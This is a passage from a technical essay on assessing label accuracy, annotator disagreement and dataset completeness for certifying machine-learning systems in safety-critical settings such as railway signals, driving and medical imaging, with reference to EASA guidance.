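This estimate is only right if genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, and usually they aren't. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) tested its method by switching 6 per cent of the labels on a set of retinal photographs between two grades of disease. Randomly switched labels include many blatant mistakes, whereas human annotators tend to go wrong on the hard cases. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,000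 classes in which an automatic method found 97 per cent of the labels moved to a random species, but only 49 per cent of those moved to a related one. Penquitt and colleagues likewise found that methods that did well on artificial errors did poorly on real ones. On KITTI, a set of street scenes, the best approach was to rank a detector's unmatched predictions by confidence. At its best setting it found 62 per cent of the errors, and 57 per cent of its flags were right. On Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, these figures fell to 44 and 28 per cent.

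Planted errors should therefore resemble the mistakes annotators make, such as labelling a distant yellow signal as red. Realistic planted errors can also help to build better detectors. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), a detector trained on three types of simulated error outperformed earlier methods on real errors too.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) introduced a widely used method for choosing which labels people should check. It needs only the recorded labels and a model's predictions. For example, if some images of railway signals have been wrongly labelled "red" or "green", the method can be used to choose which images people should check.

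1. The developer splits the images into, say, four parts, trains a model on three and uses it to predict the fourth. After four rounds, every image has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. Each prediction gives a probability for every class.
2. For each class, the developer takes all the images that carry its label and averages the probability that the model gave to that class. This average becomes the class's threshold. Say it is 0.9 for red and 0.8 for green.
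3. The algorithm assigns each image to the class whose threshold it reaches, or to the more probable one if it reaches several. An image labelled green with a 0.95 probability of red counts as "labelled green, truly red". An image with probabilities of 0.6 for red and 0.4 for green reaches neither threshold and drops out of the count.
4. The algorithm scales the counts up to the full dataset. If 1,000 images carry the green label, 800 of them reach a threshold and 16 of those count as red, then the estimate is that 2 per cent of the green labels, or 20 images, are wrong.
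5. For each image, the algorithm subtracts the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the recorded label. The 20 images with the lowest results go to human reviewers.

The separate thresholds compensate for a model that is consistently more confident about one class than another. The separate training rounds are used because a model can memorise wrong labels. Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which between 8 and 58 per cent of the labels were wrong. After 40 passes through the data, the models' predictions disagreed with at most 1.9 per cent of the labels, so a check for disagreements would have made the data look nearly clean.

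Li and colleagues propose an alternative for someone who has a finished model and its training data but cannot retrain the model. For each example, they calculate which of the model's internal numbers further training would change, and flag the example if this pattern fits another class better than the recorded one. Across 11 sets of noisy labels, an average of 94 per cent of the flags were correct, compared with 85 per cent for confident learning. But the number of flags was only 74 per cent of the number of errors, compared with 93 per cent for confident learning. Their check took 14 seconds, and the four training rounds of confident learning took about 23 minutes. For a safety-related test set, 23 minutes is a negligible delay, and finding more of the errors is probably worth the extra false alarms.

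Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. It allows a leopard to be mislabelled as a jaguar more often than as a bathtub, but treats every leopard as equally likely to be mislabelled. For signals, this would mean that annotators misread a red light as often in clear daylight as in fog. That is unlikely, and the errors the method misses may well be concentrated in fog, where the model is also weakest.

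### What audits have found

In the best-known audit of test sets, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten popular collections of images, text and audio. They showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51 per cent of the flags, and at least 3.3 per cent of all labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 0.15 per cent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10 per cent for QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

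ImageNet contains more than a million photographs. The audit covered only the 50,000 in its validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, and found 2,916 errors, or 5.8 per cent. Many of these are not label errors in the strict sense, because the workers agreed on one replacement label for only 1,428 images, or 2.9 per cent of the set. For the other 1,488, they saw both suggested objects, saw neither, or could not agree.

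The audit also missed many errors. Experts examined one randomly chosen unflagged image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and objected to 16 per cent of the labels, including 3.2 per cent for which the model's alternative was clearly right. Almost nine-tenths of the validation set was unflagged, so on these figures confident learning probably flagged fewer than half of the clearly correctable errors. The number of errors found by such a search is therefore a minimum estimate of the total.

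More recent audits cover data closer to safety-critical use. In the driving data that Penquitt and colleagues checked, experts judged the class to be wrong for 3.4 per cent of objects in KITTI, give or take 2.3 points, and for 2.4 per cent in Cityscapes, give or take 1.9. Margins this wide imply samples of only about 240 objects. The new KITTI labels, each based on at least 11 opinions, had an error rate of 3.5 per cent, so paying for many more annotators did not measurably improve the classes. Badly placed boxes were more common. Even among objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was clear to nearly everyone, misplaced boxes amounted to 5.5 per cent of KITTI's original annotations. (Objects with no box at all were the most common fault overall, but they are a matter of completeness.)

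Label errors can be much more common in medical data. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether a model can calculate medical risk scores from a patient's notes. Its creators had used GPT-4, a language model, to extract the values behind the reference labels. The auditors recalculated each score five times with a newer model and concluded that at least 27 per cent of the 1,047 test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes.

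That estimate rests mostly on one AI system checking another, but physicians also examined 50 cases, most of them without seeing either label. They agreed with the new label in 74 per cent of cases and with the original in 20 per cent. The auditors had picked these cases from those where the two labels differed most, so the 20 per cent is weak evidence about the rest of the test set. Scoring against the original labels made leading models appear 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than they were.

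The assumption that each item has one correct label is also less reliable in medicine. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked 120 X-rays from each of two public collections. For about a fifth of the images, they disagreed on whether the recorded label was correct.

### How wrong labels make a good model look bad

Consider a task with two possible answers. The model gives the wrong answer for a share *r* of the items, a share *e* of the test labels is wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. The model appears to be wrong whenever exactly one of the two is wrong, so its observed error rate is

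r(1 − e) + e(1 − r) = r + e − 2re.

If a model errs 0.1 per cent of the time and 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, the model appears to err about 1.1 per cent of the time. In a test of 100,000 images, the model gets 100 wrong and the annotators mislabel 1,000, with one image in common. On that image the wrong prediction matches the wrong label, so the test counts the prediction as correct. This leaves 99 + 999 = 1,098 apparent errors, and only the 99, or 9 per cent, are the model's.

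The wrong labels also make it harder to tell models apart. A model with twice the true error rate, 0.2 per cent, would appear to err about 1.2 per cent of the time. In a test of 10,000 images, the two models would differ by about ten apparent errors, which could easily be due to chance.

A developer who knew the label error rate *e* could rearrange the formula to find the true model error, r = (observed − e) / (1 − 2e), but would need a very precise value of *e*. If the developer knows only that *e* is between 0.9 and 1.1 per cent, an observed rate of 1.1 per cent is compatible with a true model error between zero and 0.2 per cent. Estimating a 1 per cent label error rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 random checks.

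Reviewers can save work by re-examining only the items on which the model and the label disagree. In the example, they would check 1,098 images instead of 100,000 and miss only the one image on which both were wrong. This works as long as the model's mistakes are independent of the labeling mistakes.

### How copied mistakes make a bad model look good

The model's mistakes are often not independent of the mistakes in the test labels, because the model learns from labels that the same annotators produced under the same rules. If *c* is the share of items on which the model and the label are both wrong, the observed error rate becomes r + e − 2c. A model that repeats more than half of the annotators' mistakes therefore appears more accurate than it is.

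Suppose annotators consistently label a yellow signal as green when the sun is behind it, and this affects 1 per cent of the images. A model trained on these labels learns the same mistake, and makes mistakes of its own on another 0.1 per cent. Its true error rate is 1.1 per cent, but testing it against labels with the same fault gives 0.1 per cent. Re-examining the images where the model and the labels disagree would not reveal the copied mistakes, because the model and the labels agree on those.

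*A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* shows how a review can check for wrongly recorded labels. Three epidemiologists re-scored all 44 images on which a model seemed to have missed the parasite that causes Chagas disease or reported it wrongly, and they agreed with the model on nine. Reviewing these images alone could only have raised the model's score. But the epidemiologists also reviewed 40 images on which the model and the label agreed, and they rejected the shared answer for 5 of the 20 that both had called negative. Twenty images are too few for a reliable rate, but they are enough to show that agreement between model and label is weak evidence that the label is right.

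Northcutt and colleagues found signs that large models reproduce label errors in ImageNet. They scored 34 models on the test images with clearly wrong labels, first against the original labels and then against corrected ones. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Correcting the labels barely changed the ranking across the whole test set, because these images were so few. Part of the reversal may come from how the researchers selected the images. They used a close relative of ResNet-18 to flag suspicious labels and propose replacements, which gave similar models an advantage on the corrected labels. They also did not establish whether the large models had picked up the errors from the training data or from years of tuning against the same test set.

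On the driving data, Penquitt and colleagues tested RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels. Its average precision, a combined score for finding and locating objects, was 78.5 against those labels but 27.3 against the new ones. The score of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector they had not trained on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Much of this gap comes from different annotation rules, since KITTI deliberately left some regions unlabelled. But testing against the original labels could not have revealed that RT-DETR had learned to ignore plainly visible objects.

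The best protection against annotators' habitual mistakes is to get test labels from a source that isn't prone to the same mistakes. For example, a railway could compare its labels with the signalling system's log of which light was lit, provided that the clocks are synchronised.

### How many labels to check

A reviewer who has to accept a dataset needs an upper limit on its error rate. A random sample can provide one, but a search for errors can't, because it finds only some of them. If a share *p* of the labels is wrong, the probability that *n* random checks find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/n, so after *n* checks without an error, the reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3/n. If the checks find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

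The last column below assumes 67 seconds per label, the average time that the ImageNet experts took.

| Label error rate to be shown | Checks needed if none finds an error | Checks needed if one does | Expert time with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 470 | 6 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 56 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,000 | 560 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 | 5,600 hours |

Most projects have the resources to demonstrate a label error rate of 10⁻³. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ would take one expert about three years and require 300,000 labels, which is more than many test sets contain. In a test set of 20,000 labels, one wrong label already puts the error rate above 10⁻⁵, so the developer would have to show that every label is correct.

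These figures assume perfect checkers. If the checkers miss 20 per cent of wrong labels, 3,000 checks provide only as much evidence as 2,400 perfect ones, and showing an error rate of 10⁻³ takes 3,750 checks. The percentage they miss can be estimated from the share of planted errors they miss. A larger sample will not help if the checkers share the annotators' misunderstanding.

The limit also applies only to the dataset as a whole. If 2 per cent of the images show fog, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 60 of them. Even if all 60 labels are right, up to 5 per cent of the fog labels in the full dataset could be wrong. A developer who wants the same assurance for fog has to sample the fog images separately.

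### EASA's guidance on accuracy

EASA covers accuracy in an anticipated means of compliance called DM-07-3. It asks developers to identify errors and bias, eliminate unwanted bias and control the variance of the data. It names six sources of trouble:

- errors already present in the source data
- errors introduced by sensors
- reliance on a single source
- sampling
- mistakes made while cleaning the data or removing outliers
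- annotation errors

It also asks for "special attention" to verifying the labels that serve as the ground truth.

This list of causes is useful, and an audit of labels would miss several of them, such as a change of camera. But DM-07-3 contains no measure of accuracy and no threshold. A developer could therefore claim to have paid special attention after checking either 100 labels or 300,000, even though finding no errors in 100 labels would not rule out an error rate of 3 per cent.

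The omission matters because EASA also expects developers to feed the model's final test performance back into the safety assessment. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, the measured error rate could be 1.1 per cent for a model that errs 0.1 per cent of the time, which could delay a good product. The measured rate could also be dangerously low, at 0.1 per cent for a model that errs 1.1 per cent of the time.

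The tolerable error rate depends on the function, so there is good reason not to set one limit for all of aviation. But EASA could require every developer to state a rate, a confidence level and a method of checking, much as the accuracy requirement for a runway threshold states a distance and a confidence level. For a signal reader, such a data quality requirement (DQR) might require 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 in 1,000 test labels is wrong for each combination of signal colour and lighting condition. It could also require that the checkers not see the recorded label and that they catch at least 90 per cent of planted errors. With three colours and four lighting conditions, this would take about 40,000 checks if none found an error.

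Many developers will need a figure of this kind anyway. EASA expects a company that outsources annotation to decide which DQRs the supplier has to achieve, and "special attention" is too vague a requirement to enforce.

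## What can accuracy mean when experts disagree about the correct label?

A surveyor who doubts the recorded position of a runway threshold can measure it again with a better instrument, and a state can name the authoritative source for the published value. For many labels, there is no better instrument and no authoritative source. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight pathologists with a median of 34 years' experience to classify 792 skin lesions from scanned biopsy slides. The possible answers were invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, naevus (a mole) and anything else. All eight agreed on 424 lesions, or 53.5 per cent. For 72 lesions, no answer received more than four votes.

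Doctors normally treat a pathologist's reading of a biopsy as the final test for skin cancer, so if one of those 72 slides is labeled "invasive melanoma", an auditor has nothing better to check the label against. Any label error rate for the dataset must either exclude these lesions or depend on someone's choice of label for them.

### Why annotators disagree

Better annotation can remove some kinds of disagreement but not others.

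| Cause | Example from a railway | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless work | An annotator clicks "green" for a plainly red signal | Training, second checks, better tools |
| Unclear rules | The rules don't say whether a signal half hidden by a tree counts as visible | A clearer rule |
| Insufficient evidence in the input | A distant signal covers four pixels | A better camera, a later image or another source |
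| Differing judgement | Annotators differ on whether a person beside the track is about to cross | A decision about whose judgement to follow |

A careless label is simply a label error. Disputed labels in the strict sense come from insufficient evidence and differing judgement.

*CheXthought* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, gives an example of an unclear category. Across 22,712 images that at least two doctors had read, the doctors agreed poorly on the label "Pleural Other", which combines thickening, plaques, calcification and scarring of the lining of the lungs. They tended to name the specific condition instead of the umbrella term, so separate labels would probably remove much of the disagreement.

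Adding annotators helps little when the input lacks the evidence needed to choose a label. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) examined the pedestrians on which annotators agreed least and found that many were distant, badly lit or partly hidden in crowds. More annotations of these pedestrians would give a more precise estimate of the disagreement but would not resolve it.

A three-to-two split could come from any row of the table, so someone has to look at the cases to find the cause. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, discussed their most uncertain skin images with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a few cases to annotators' mistakes. The exercise was small and informal, but a developer could do the same with a random sample of disputed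 labels before paying for more annotation.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It can be misleading when one class is rare. Suppose annotators A and B each check 100 images for an obstacle on the track.

| | B: obstacle | B: no obstacle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: obstacle | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A: no obstacle | 4 | 90 | 94 |
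| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 92 images. But two people who each reported obstacles in a random 6 per cent of images would agree on 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.7 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far the observed agreement *p*ₒ exceeds this chance agreement *p*ₑ, as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29.

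A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If both annotators had reported obstacles in half the images, the same 92 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. Because kappa depends heavily on how common each class is, a certifier should ask for the table as well. In this one, A and B both saw an obstacle in only 2 of the 10 images where at least one of them did.

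Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Haggenmüller and colleagues calculated 0.70 for their eight pathologists overall, but only 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma, where all eight agreed on just 10 of 73 lesions. A single kappa for the whole dataset would not have shown that agreement was lowest for this class.

Annotators with the same training can make the same mistake, so high agreement does not prove that labels are correct. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined skin images that both AI models and dermatologists tended to misclassify. The dermatologists' agreement with the recorded label was 0.08 on these images, compared with 0.61 on a control set. Their agreement with one another was 0.28, compared with 0.46 on the control set, which is a smaller drop. Choosing images that people get wrong necessarily lowers agreement with the label, but the remaining agreement among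 the dermatologists suggests that they were partly converging on the same wrong answers.

Even a unanimous panel may not establish the correct label. In 11 of the 792 cases that Haggenmüller and colleagues studied, all eight experts agreed on a diagnosis that contradicted the hospital pathologist's. The panel had no access to the special stains that hospitals can use on difficult slides, so the hospital pathologist may sometimes have had better evidence.

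### The Dawid–Skene model

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a method that estimates the correct labels and each annotator's reliability together. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they developed it to work out patients' true answers from recorded ones. It works as follows:

1. For each item, start with a rough estimate of the label, such as the share of votes for each class.
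2. Treat these estimates as correct. Calculate how common each class is and how often each annotator gives each answer for each class. This table of answers is the annotator's *confusion matrix*.
3. For each item and each class, multiply the frequency of the class by the probability that every annotator would have answered as they did if that class were correct. Scale the results so that they add up to one.
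4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The method gives a probability for every label without requiring the correct answers. Step 3 is easiest to follow when the reliabilities are already known.

Suppose three annotators check an image of the track for obstacles. Each is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not there is an obstacle, and they make their mistakes independently. Two report an obstacle and one does not. If there is an obstacle, the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. If there isn't, it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The answers are nine times as likely with an obstacle as without one, so if half of all images contain obstacles, the probability that this image does is 90 per cent.

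If only 1 per cent of images contain obstacles, the probability is

(0.01 × 0.081) / (0.01 × 0.081 + 0.99 × 0.009) ≈ 0.08.

Among 100,000 images, 1,000 would show an obstacle. The annotators would vote two to one for an obstacle on about 243 of these, and on about 2,673 of the 99,000 images without one. A majority vote would label all 2,916 images "obstacle", and 92 per cent of these labels would be wrong. The majority label would still be right for 97 per cent of the whole dataset, so these errors would be hard to detect from overall accuracy.

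Changing all 2,916 labels to "no obstacle" would reduce the number of errors, but it would also erase almost a quarter of the real obstacles. For a rare hazard, it seems better to send such images to more annotators or look for other evidence than to accept the more probable label.

The result depends on which kind of mistake annotators make. If they still notice 90 per cent of obstacles but report a non-existent one in only 1 per cent of clear images, the same two-to-one vote makes an obstacle 89 per cent likely. This is why Dawid and Skene used a full confusion matrix for each annotator instead of a single reliability figure. That matrix is hard to estimate for rare classes, though, because each annotator labels few examples of them.

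The model also assumes that annotators make their errors independently for a given correct label. If low sun makes most of them misread a signal in the same way, the model will treat their answer as correct and lower its reliability estimate for anyone who read the signal properly. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the model also ignores the difficulty of individual items. GLAD, an extension described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), estimates each item's difficulty as well as each annotator's ability. A certifier who receives labels from any such model needs evidence that its assumptions hold, such as a comparison with items whose correct label is known from another source.

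There are at least five ways to redefine accuracy for labels that remain in dispute.

### Conformity to the annotation rules

Saeeda distinguishes accuracy, which compares a label with a known truth, from consistency, which concerns whether different annotators would give the same label. A developer can instead define an accurate label as the one a trained person would assign by following the written rules, so that the rules replace the known truth as the standard for accuracy.

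Its main advantage is that a certifier can check it. The certifier could have a second team label a random sample under the same rules, trace each rule to a requirement of the function, and ask what happened to old labels when the rules changed. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of annotation for automated driving, reports that teams often revise their requirements after finding gaps, which leaves datasets inconsistent.

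However, written rules do not guarantee repeatable labels. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), annotators graded how much cloud obscured the view in outdoor camera images. The person whose labels served as the reference graded 232 images again after three months and changed the exact label on 54 per cent of them. Among the 161 images that received a visibility grade both times, 94 per cent stayed within one grade and 89 per cent stayed in the same broad group, "good" or "poor". If the function depends only on whether visibility is good or poor, the developer can use the two broad groups to avoid much of the disagreement.

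Labels that conform to the annotation rules can also be unsafe. If the rules exclude pedestrians less than 40 pixels tall, every label may conform while the model learns to ignore distant pedestrians. The certifier therefore has to assess the rules as well as how faithfully annotators followed them.

### Agreement with an expert panel

In medicine, the reference label is often a panel's verdict. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, notes that current reporting guidance recommends the term "reference standard" instead of "ground truth" when labels may be uncertain. The change is useful because a different panel might give a different verdict.

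The procedure for settling ties can matter as much as the choice of experts. Haggenmüller and colleagues left the 72 lesions without a majority diagnosis to the most experienced pathologist on the panel, who labelled 37 of them invasive melanoma. This pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often, and non-invasive melanoma less often, than any other panel member. The decisions may have been right, but testing a model on these lesions partly measures its agreement with one person.

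Olayinka tested how stable an AI's agreement with experts is by keeping the AI's answers fixed. Five pathologists had recorded whether they detected a cell nucleus at each of 1,144 places in breast-cancer slides, first unaided and later with suggestions from a different AI. The fixed AI matched them 54.7 per cent of the time in both rounds. But among 5,188 pairs of answers, 19.6 per cent switched between matching the AI and not matching it. Nearly equal numbers switched in each direction, so they barely affected the average.

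Estimates of how often the AI would agree with a new pathologist ranged from about 41 to 65 per cent, depending on the statistical assumptions and the slides included. The study shows that a stable average score is poor evidence of stable labels, but it cannot show whether the AI's suggestions caused the label changes, because the suggestions always came second and the slides came from only five patients.

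A certifier could examine the panel members' qualifications, the tie-breaking rule and the votes cast before any discussion, though these early votes are easily lost. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, three radiologists judged dental X-rays independently, discussed the cases on which they differed, and settled any remaining disagreements by a two-to-one vote. The paper gives the use of a consensus reference as the reason for not testing agreement between them, although their independent judgements would have made such a test possible.

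An AI tool's answers should not count towards the majority opinion used to judge them. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary, criticises a study that counted them, which meant that the answers partly determined whether they were marked correct.

Low agreement within the panel also makes accuracy less informative. If experts split 55 to 45 on every image in a test, a typical expert will match the majority label only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone tossing a coin. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the more general point that when the reference is very uncertain, ordinary accuracy may fail to distinguish an expert from someone who labels at random.

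### A distribution over labels

A developer can use a *soft label*, which records the share of annotators who gave each answer, instead of choosing one answer. If seven out of ten annotators say that a person is about to cross the road, the label is 70 per cent "crossing" and 30 per cent "not crossing".

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that disagreement about labels is often useful information that should be kept. Plank distinguishes errors, such as slips of attention, from plausible variation, where an item is ambiguous or has several acceptable answers. Majority voting hides this variation, and deleting items with low agreement wastes data. Plank therefore asks developers to publish each annotator's labels and to evaluate models against the full distribution of answers as well as a single correct answer.

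CIFAR-10H is the best-known dataset of this kind. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 people on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and ship. They then trained eight kinds of neural network on either the soft labels or the original single labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent on a set of photographs much less similar to CIFAR-10. Networks trained on soft labels were also less confident when they were wrong.

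These gains are modest, and the researchers measured them against ordinary single labels. The experiment therefore supports soft labels as training data more than as a definition of accuracy. The disagreement in CIFAR-10H is also limited. Stutz and colleagues reanalysed the data and found only 178 images, or 1.8 per cent of the set, on which the leading label was less than 99 per cent certain (the paper prints 0.2 per cent, apparently by mistake).

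Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and low resolution makes people's answers vary more. The photographer presumably knew whether the animal in a blurry image was a cat or a dog, so the votes describe how ambiguous the image is. Similarly, if seven out of ten people think a signal in fog is green, the chance that it is green is not necessarily 70 per cent. *Position* (2026) goes further than Plank and holds that every ground truth is a human construction, which seems too strong for a signal lamp whose state appears in an electrical log. Plank's case is more convincing for judgements such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross.

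Some developers take the opposite approach and remove doubtful cases. *nuReasoning* (2026), a driving dataset, drops cases that remain ambiguous after expert review. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* excluded scans on which three senior radiologists could not settle the diagnosis, to keep the reference reliable. Removing these cases makes the accuracy figure easier to interpret, but the figure then applies only to clear cases, and the system in service will also receive unclear ones. At a minimum, the certifier needs to know how many cases the developer removed and how the model behaves on them.

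Soft labels also show how far a detector's probabilities are from people's answers, which standard scores do not measure. Penquitt and colleagues found no correlation (r = −0.02) between this distance and a detector's average precision. A detector could therefore score well while being certain about objects on which people disagreed.

A certifier could check that the annotators worked independently, that the developer kept their individual answers and that a second group would produce a similar distribution. The number of annotators matters because a small group gives an imprecise estimate. If seven out of ten choose a label, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share in the wider pool of annotators runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. The developer also has to specify what the system should do with the distribution, such as whether a car should brake when three out of ten annotators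 see a pedestrian.

For questions about actions, a set of acceptable answers may be more useful than a distribution. *CoLT-Drive* (2026) labels each driving scene with a set of acceptable combinations of speed and lane choice, agreed on by three reviewers. Its agreement statistic counts overlapping sets as partial agreement, since two reviewers who differ over one extra manoeuvre disagree less than two whose sets do not overlap.

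### A later outcome

Sometimes better evidence becomes available after the input is recorded. A biopsy can settle the diagnosis when a skin photograph is ambiguous, and the signalling log can show which lamp was lit. Using such evidence is the closest equivalent to remeasuring a runway threshold with a better instrument. Where it exists, it is usually the strongest reference for a test set.

The outcome may still depend on human judgement. Haggenmüller and colleagues' panel disagreed with the hospitals' own pathologists on 14.9 per cent of biopsies. Outcomes are also available for only some cases. Doctors don't cut out moles that look harmless, so a dataset of biopsies contains few of the ordinary moles that would make up most of a screening tool's cases.

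The correct outcome may not be recognisable from the input. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* used CT scans to decide whether each patient had any of seven abnormalities. Radiologists then marked each abnormality as visible or not visible on the chest X-ray that the AI received. An AI that misses a fracture that is not visible on the X-ray has not misread the image, but the patient still has an undetected fracture. The safety assessment needs the miss rate for all fractures, while the developer can learn more about the model's faults from the visible ones. The radiologists had already seen the CT scans, which may have made some faint signs look more obvious than they were.

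For predictions of behaviour, the outcome can be the wrong reference for judging accuracy. If a pedestrian steps towards the road and then stops, a driver who slows down is still right to do so, even though the pedestrian does not cross.

A certifier could check how much time passed between the input and the outcome, what share of cases have an outcome, why the others lack one, and how often the outcome itself is wrong.

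### A label with a stated uncertainty

Labels that mark a position can have a tolerance at a stated confidence, like the coordinates of a runway threshold. Suppose people marking a runway corner in an image scatter around their average position with a standard deviation of 2 pixels both horizontally and vertically. At 95 per cent confidence, one person's mark is then uncertain by about 4 pixels in each direction, and the average of ten marks by about 1.2 pixels. A certifier could check the tolerance by having people repeat some of the marks. The scatter would not reveal a mistake that everyone makes, though, and annotators have no equivalent of a surveyor's calibrated instruments for detecting one.

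Error in a class label such as "melanoma" can't be measured as a distance. Stutz and colleagues offer the nearest equivalent in a test of AI models that choose between 419 skin conditions. Each dermatologist ranked the likely conditions, with ties allowed. A statistical model generated 1,000 probability distributions over the conditions from these rankings. The less the researchers trusted the dermatologists, the more the distributions varied. For each distribution, the researchers treated the most probable condition as correct and scored the AI models against it.

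The *annotation certainty* of a case is the share of distributions with the same leading condition. In one example, six dermatologists were divided mainly between melanoma and haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. One AI model included only haemangioma among its three suggestions and was right in 70 per cent of the distributions. Another included both conditions and was right in all of them. If the case had carried the single label "haemangioma", both models would have been scored as correct, even though the first had left out a possible cancer.

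At least a quarter of the cases had substantial uncertainty. With a medium level of trust in the dermatologists, a model's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable sets of labels. A 2-point difference between two products could therefore depend on how the developer resolved the dermatologists' disagreements.

The method's weak point is the level of trust placed in the annotators. Stutz and colleagues had no measurement of it, so they tried a range of values. A developer who assumed perfectly reliable annotators would get an annotation certainty of 100 per cent for every case. A certifier should therefore ask for results at several levels of trust and compare the least favourable with the safety requirement. Where later outcomes exist for some cases, the certifier can also check the stated certainties against them. About 90 per cent of the labels with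 a certainty of 90 per cent should turn out to be right.

A simpler method avoids the trust setting by scoring every disputed label first in the model's favour and then against it. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images contains 200 disputed labels, and the model makes 10 errors on the other 9,800. If the undisputed labels are correct, its error rate is between 0.1 and 2.1 per cent. If the function allows at most 0.5 per cent, the developer needs better evidence showing that the model is right on at least 160 of the disputed images.

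## When is a dataset complete if the possible inputs cannot be listed?

A driving dataset can be incomplete even if every label in it is correct. The camera may have dropped some images, an annotator may have overlooked a pedestrian, or the recordings may include no driving in snow.

A navigation database is complete when every required item is present, and the same check works equally well for images dropped from a dataset. Whether an overlooked pedestrian in an image counts as a gap depends on the annotation rules. A dataset with no images of snow is the hardest case, because there is no list of required driving conditions to check it against.

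### Missing records and fields

A developer can find missing records by comparing the dataset with the collection plan. A camera that takes 10 images a second should produce 6,000 in ten minutes, so a folder with 5,940 images is missing 60. A script can then look for empty fields, such as a missing time or position.

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project for EASA, gives a simple measure of completeness, the share of records with no missing values. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records with 10 fields each, and 50 values are missing. The measure is 95 per cent if the missing values are in 50 different records, but 99.5 per cent if they are all in five records. A data quality requirement (DQR) should therefore specify whether it counts records or values.

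The reason data is missing also matters. Losing 60 images at random does little harm, but a camera that fails in heavy rain removes the images that are hardest to replace. EASA describes handling missing values by either deleting the record or filling the gap, generally with the average. Either method raises measured completeness to 100 per cent, but deletion may remove a whole weather condition, and an average visibility is wrong for a record made in dense fog.

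### Missing labels

If the annotation rules require a box around every pedestrian at least 40 pixels tall, a missing box is a fault for a pedestrian 60 pixels tall but not for one of 30. The rules also have to cover crowds, reflections, and people inside vehicles or on posters. Otherwise, two inspectors could count different numbers of omissions in the same image.

Omitted boxes were the most common fault that Penquitt and colleagues found in driving data, and they do more harm than an empty field. Training treats an area without a box as background, so the model learns to ignore a pedestrian there. In a test, detecting an unmarked pedestrian counts as a false alarm, and missing one carries no penalty.

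Comparing the labels of two annotators who worked separately gives an estimate of how many pedestrians both missed. Suppose A marks 90 pedestrians and B marks 80, including 72 of the people A marked. B found 80 per cent of A's pedestrians, so B probably found about 80 per cent of all the pedestrians, which puts the total at about 100. Together the annotators marked 98, so they probably both missed two. This assumes that they miss people independently. Someone in dark clothes at night is hard for both to see, so the number both missed is likely to be higher.

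Even a dataset with no omissions may lack labels for pedestrians that the car must react to, if the rules exclude them.

### Dividing the operational design domain into cells

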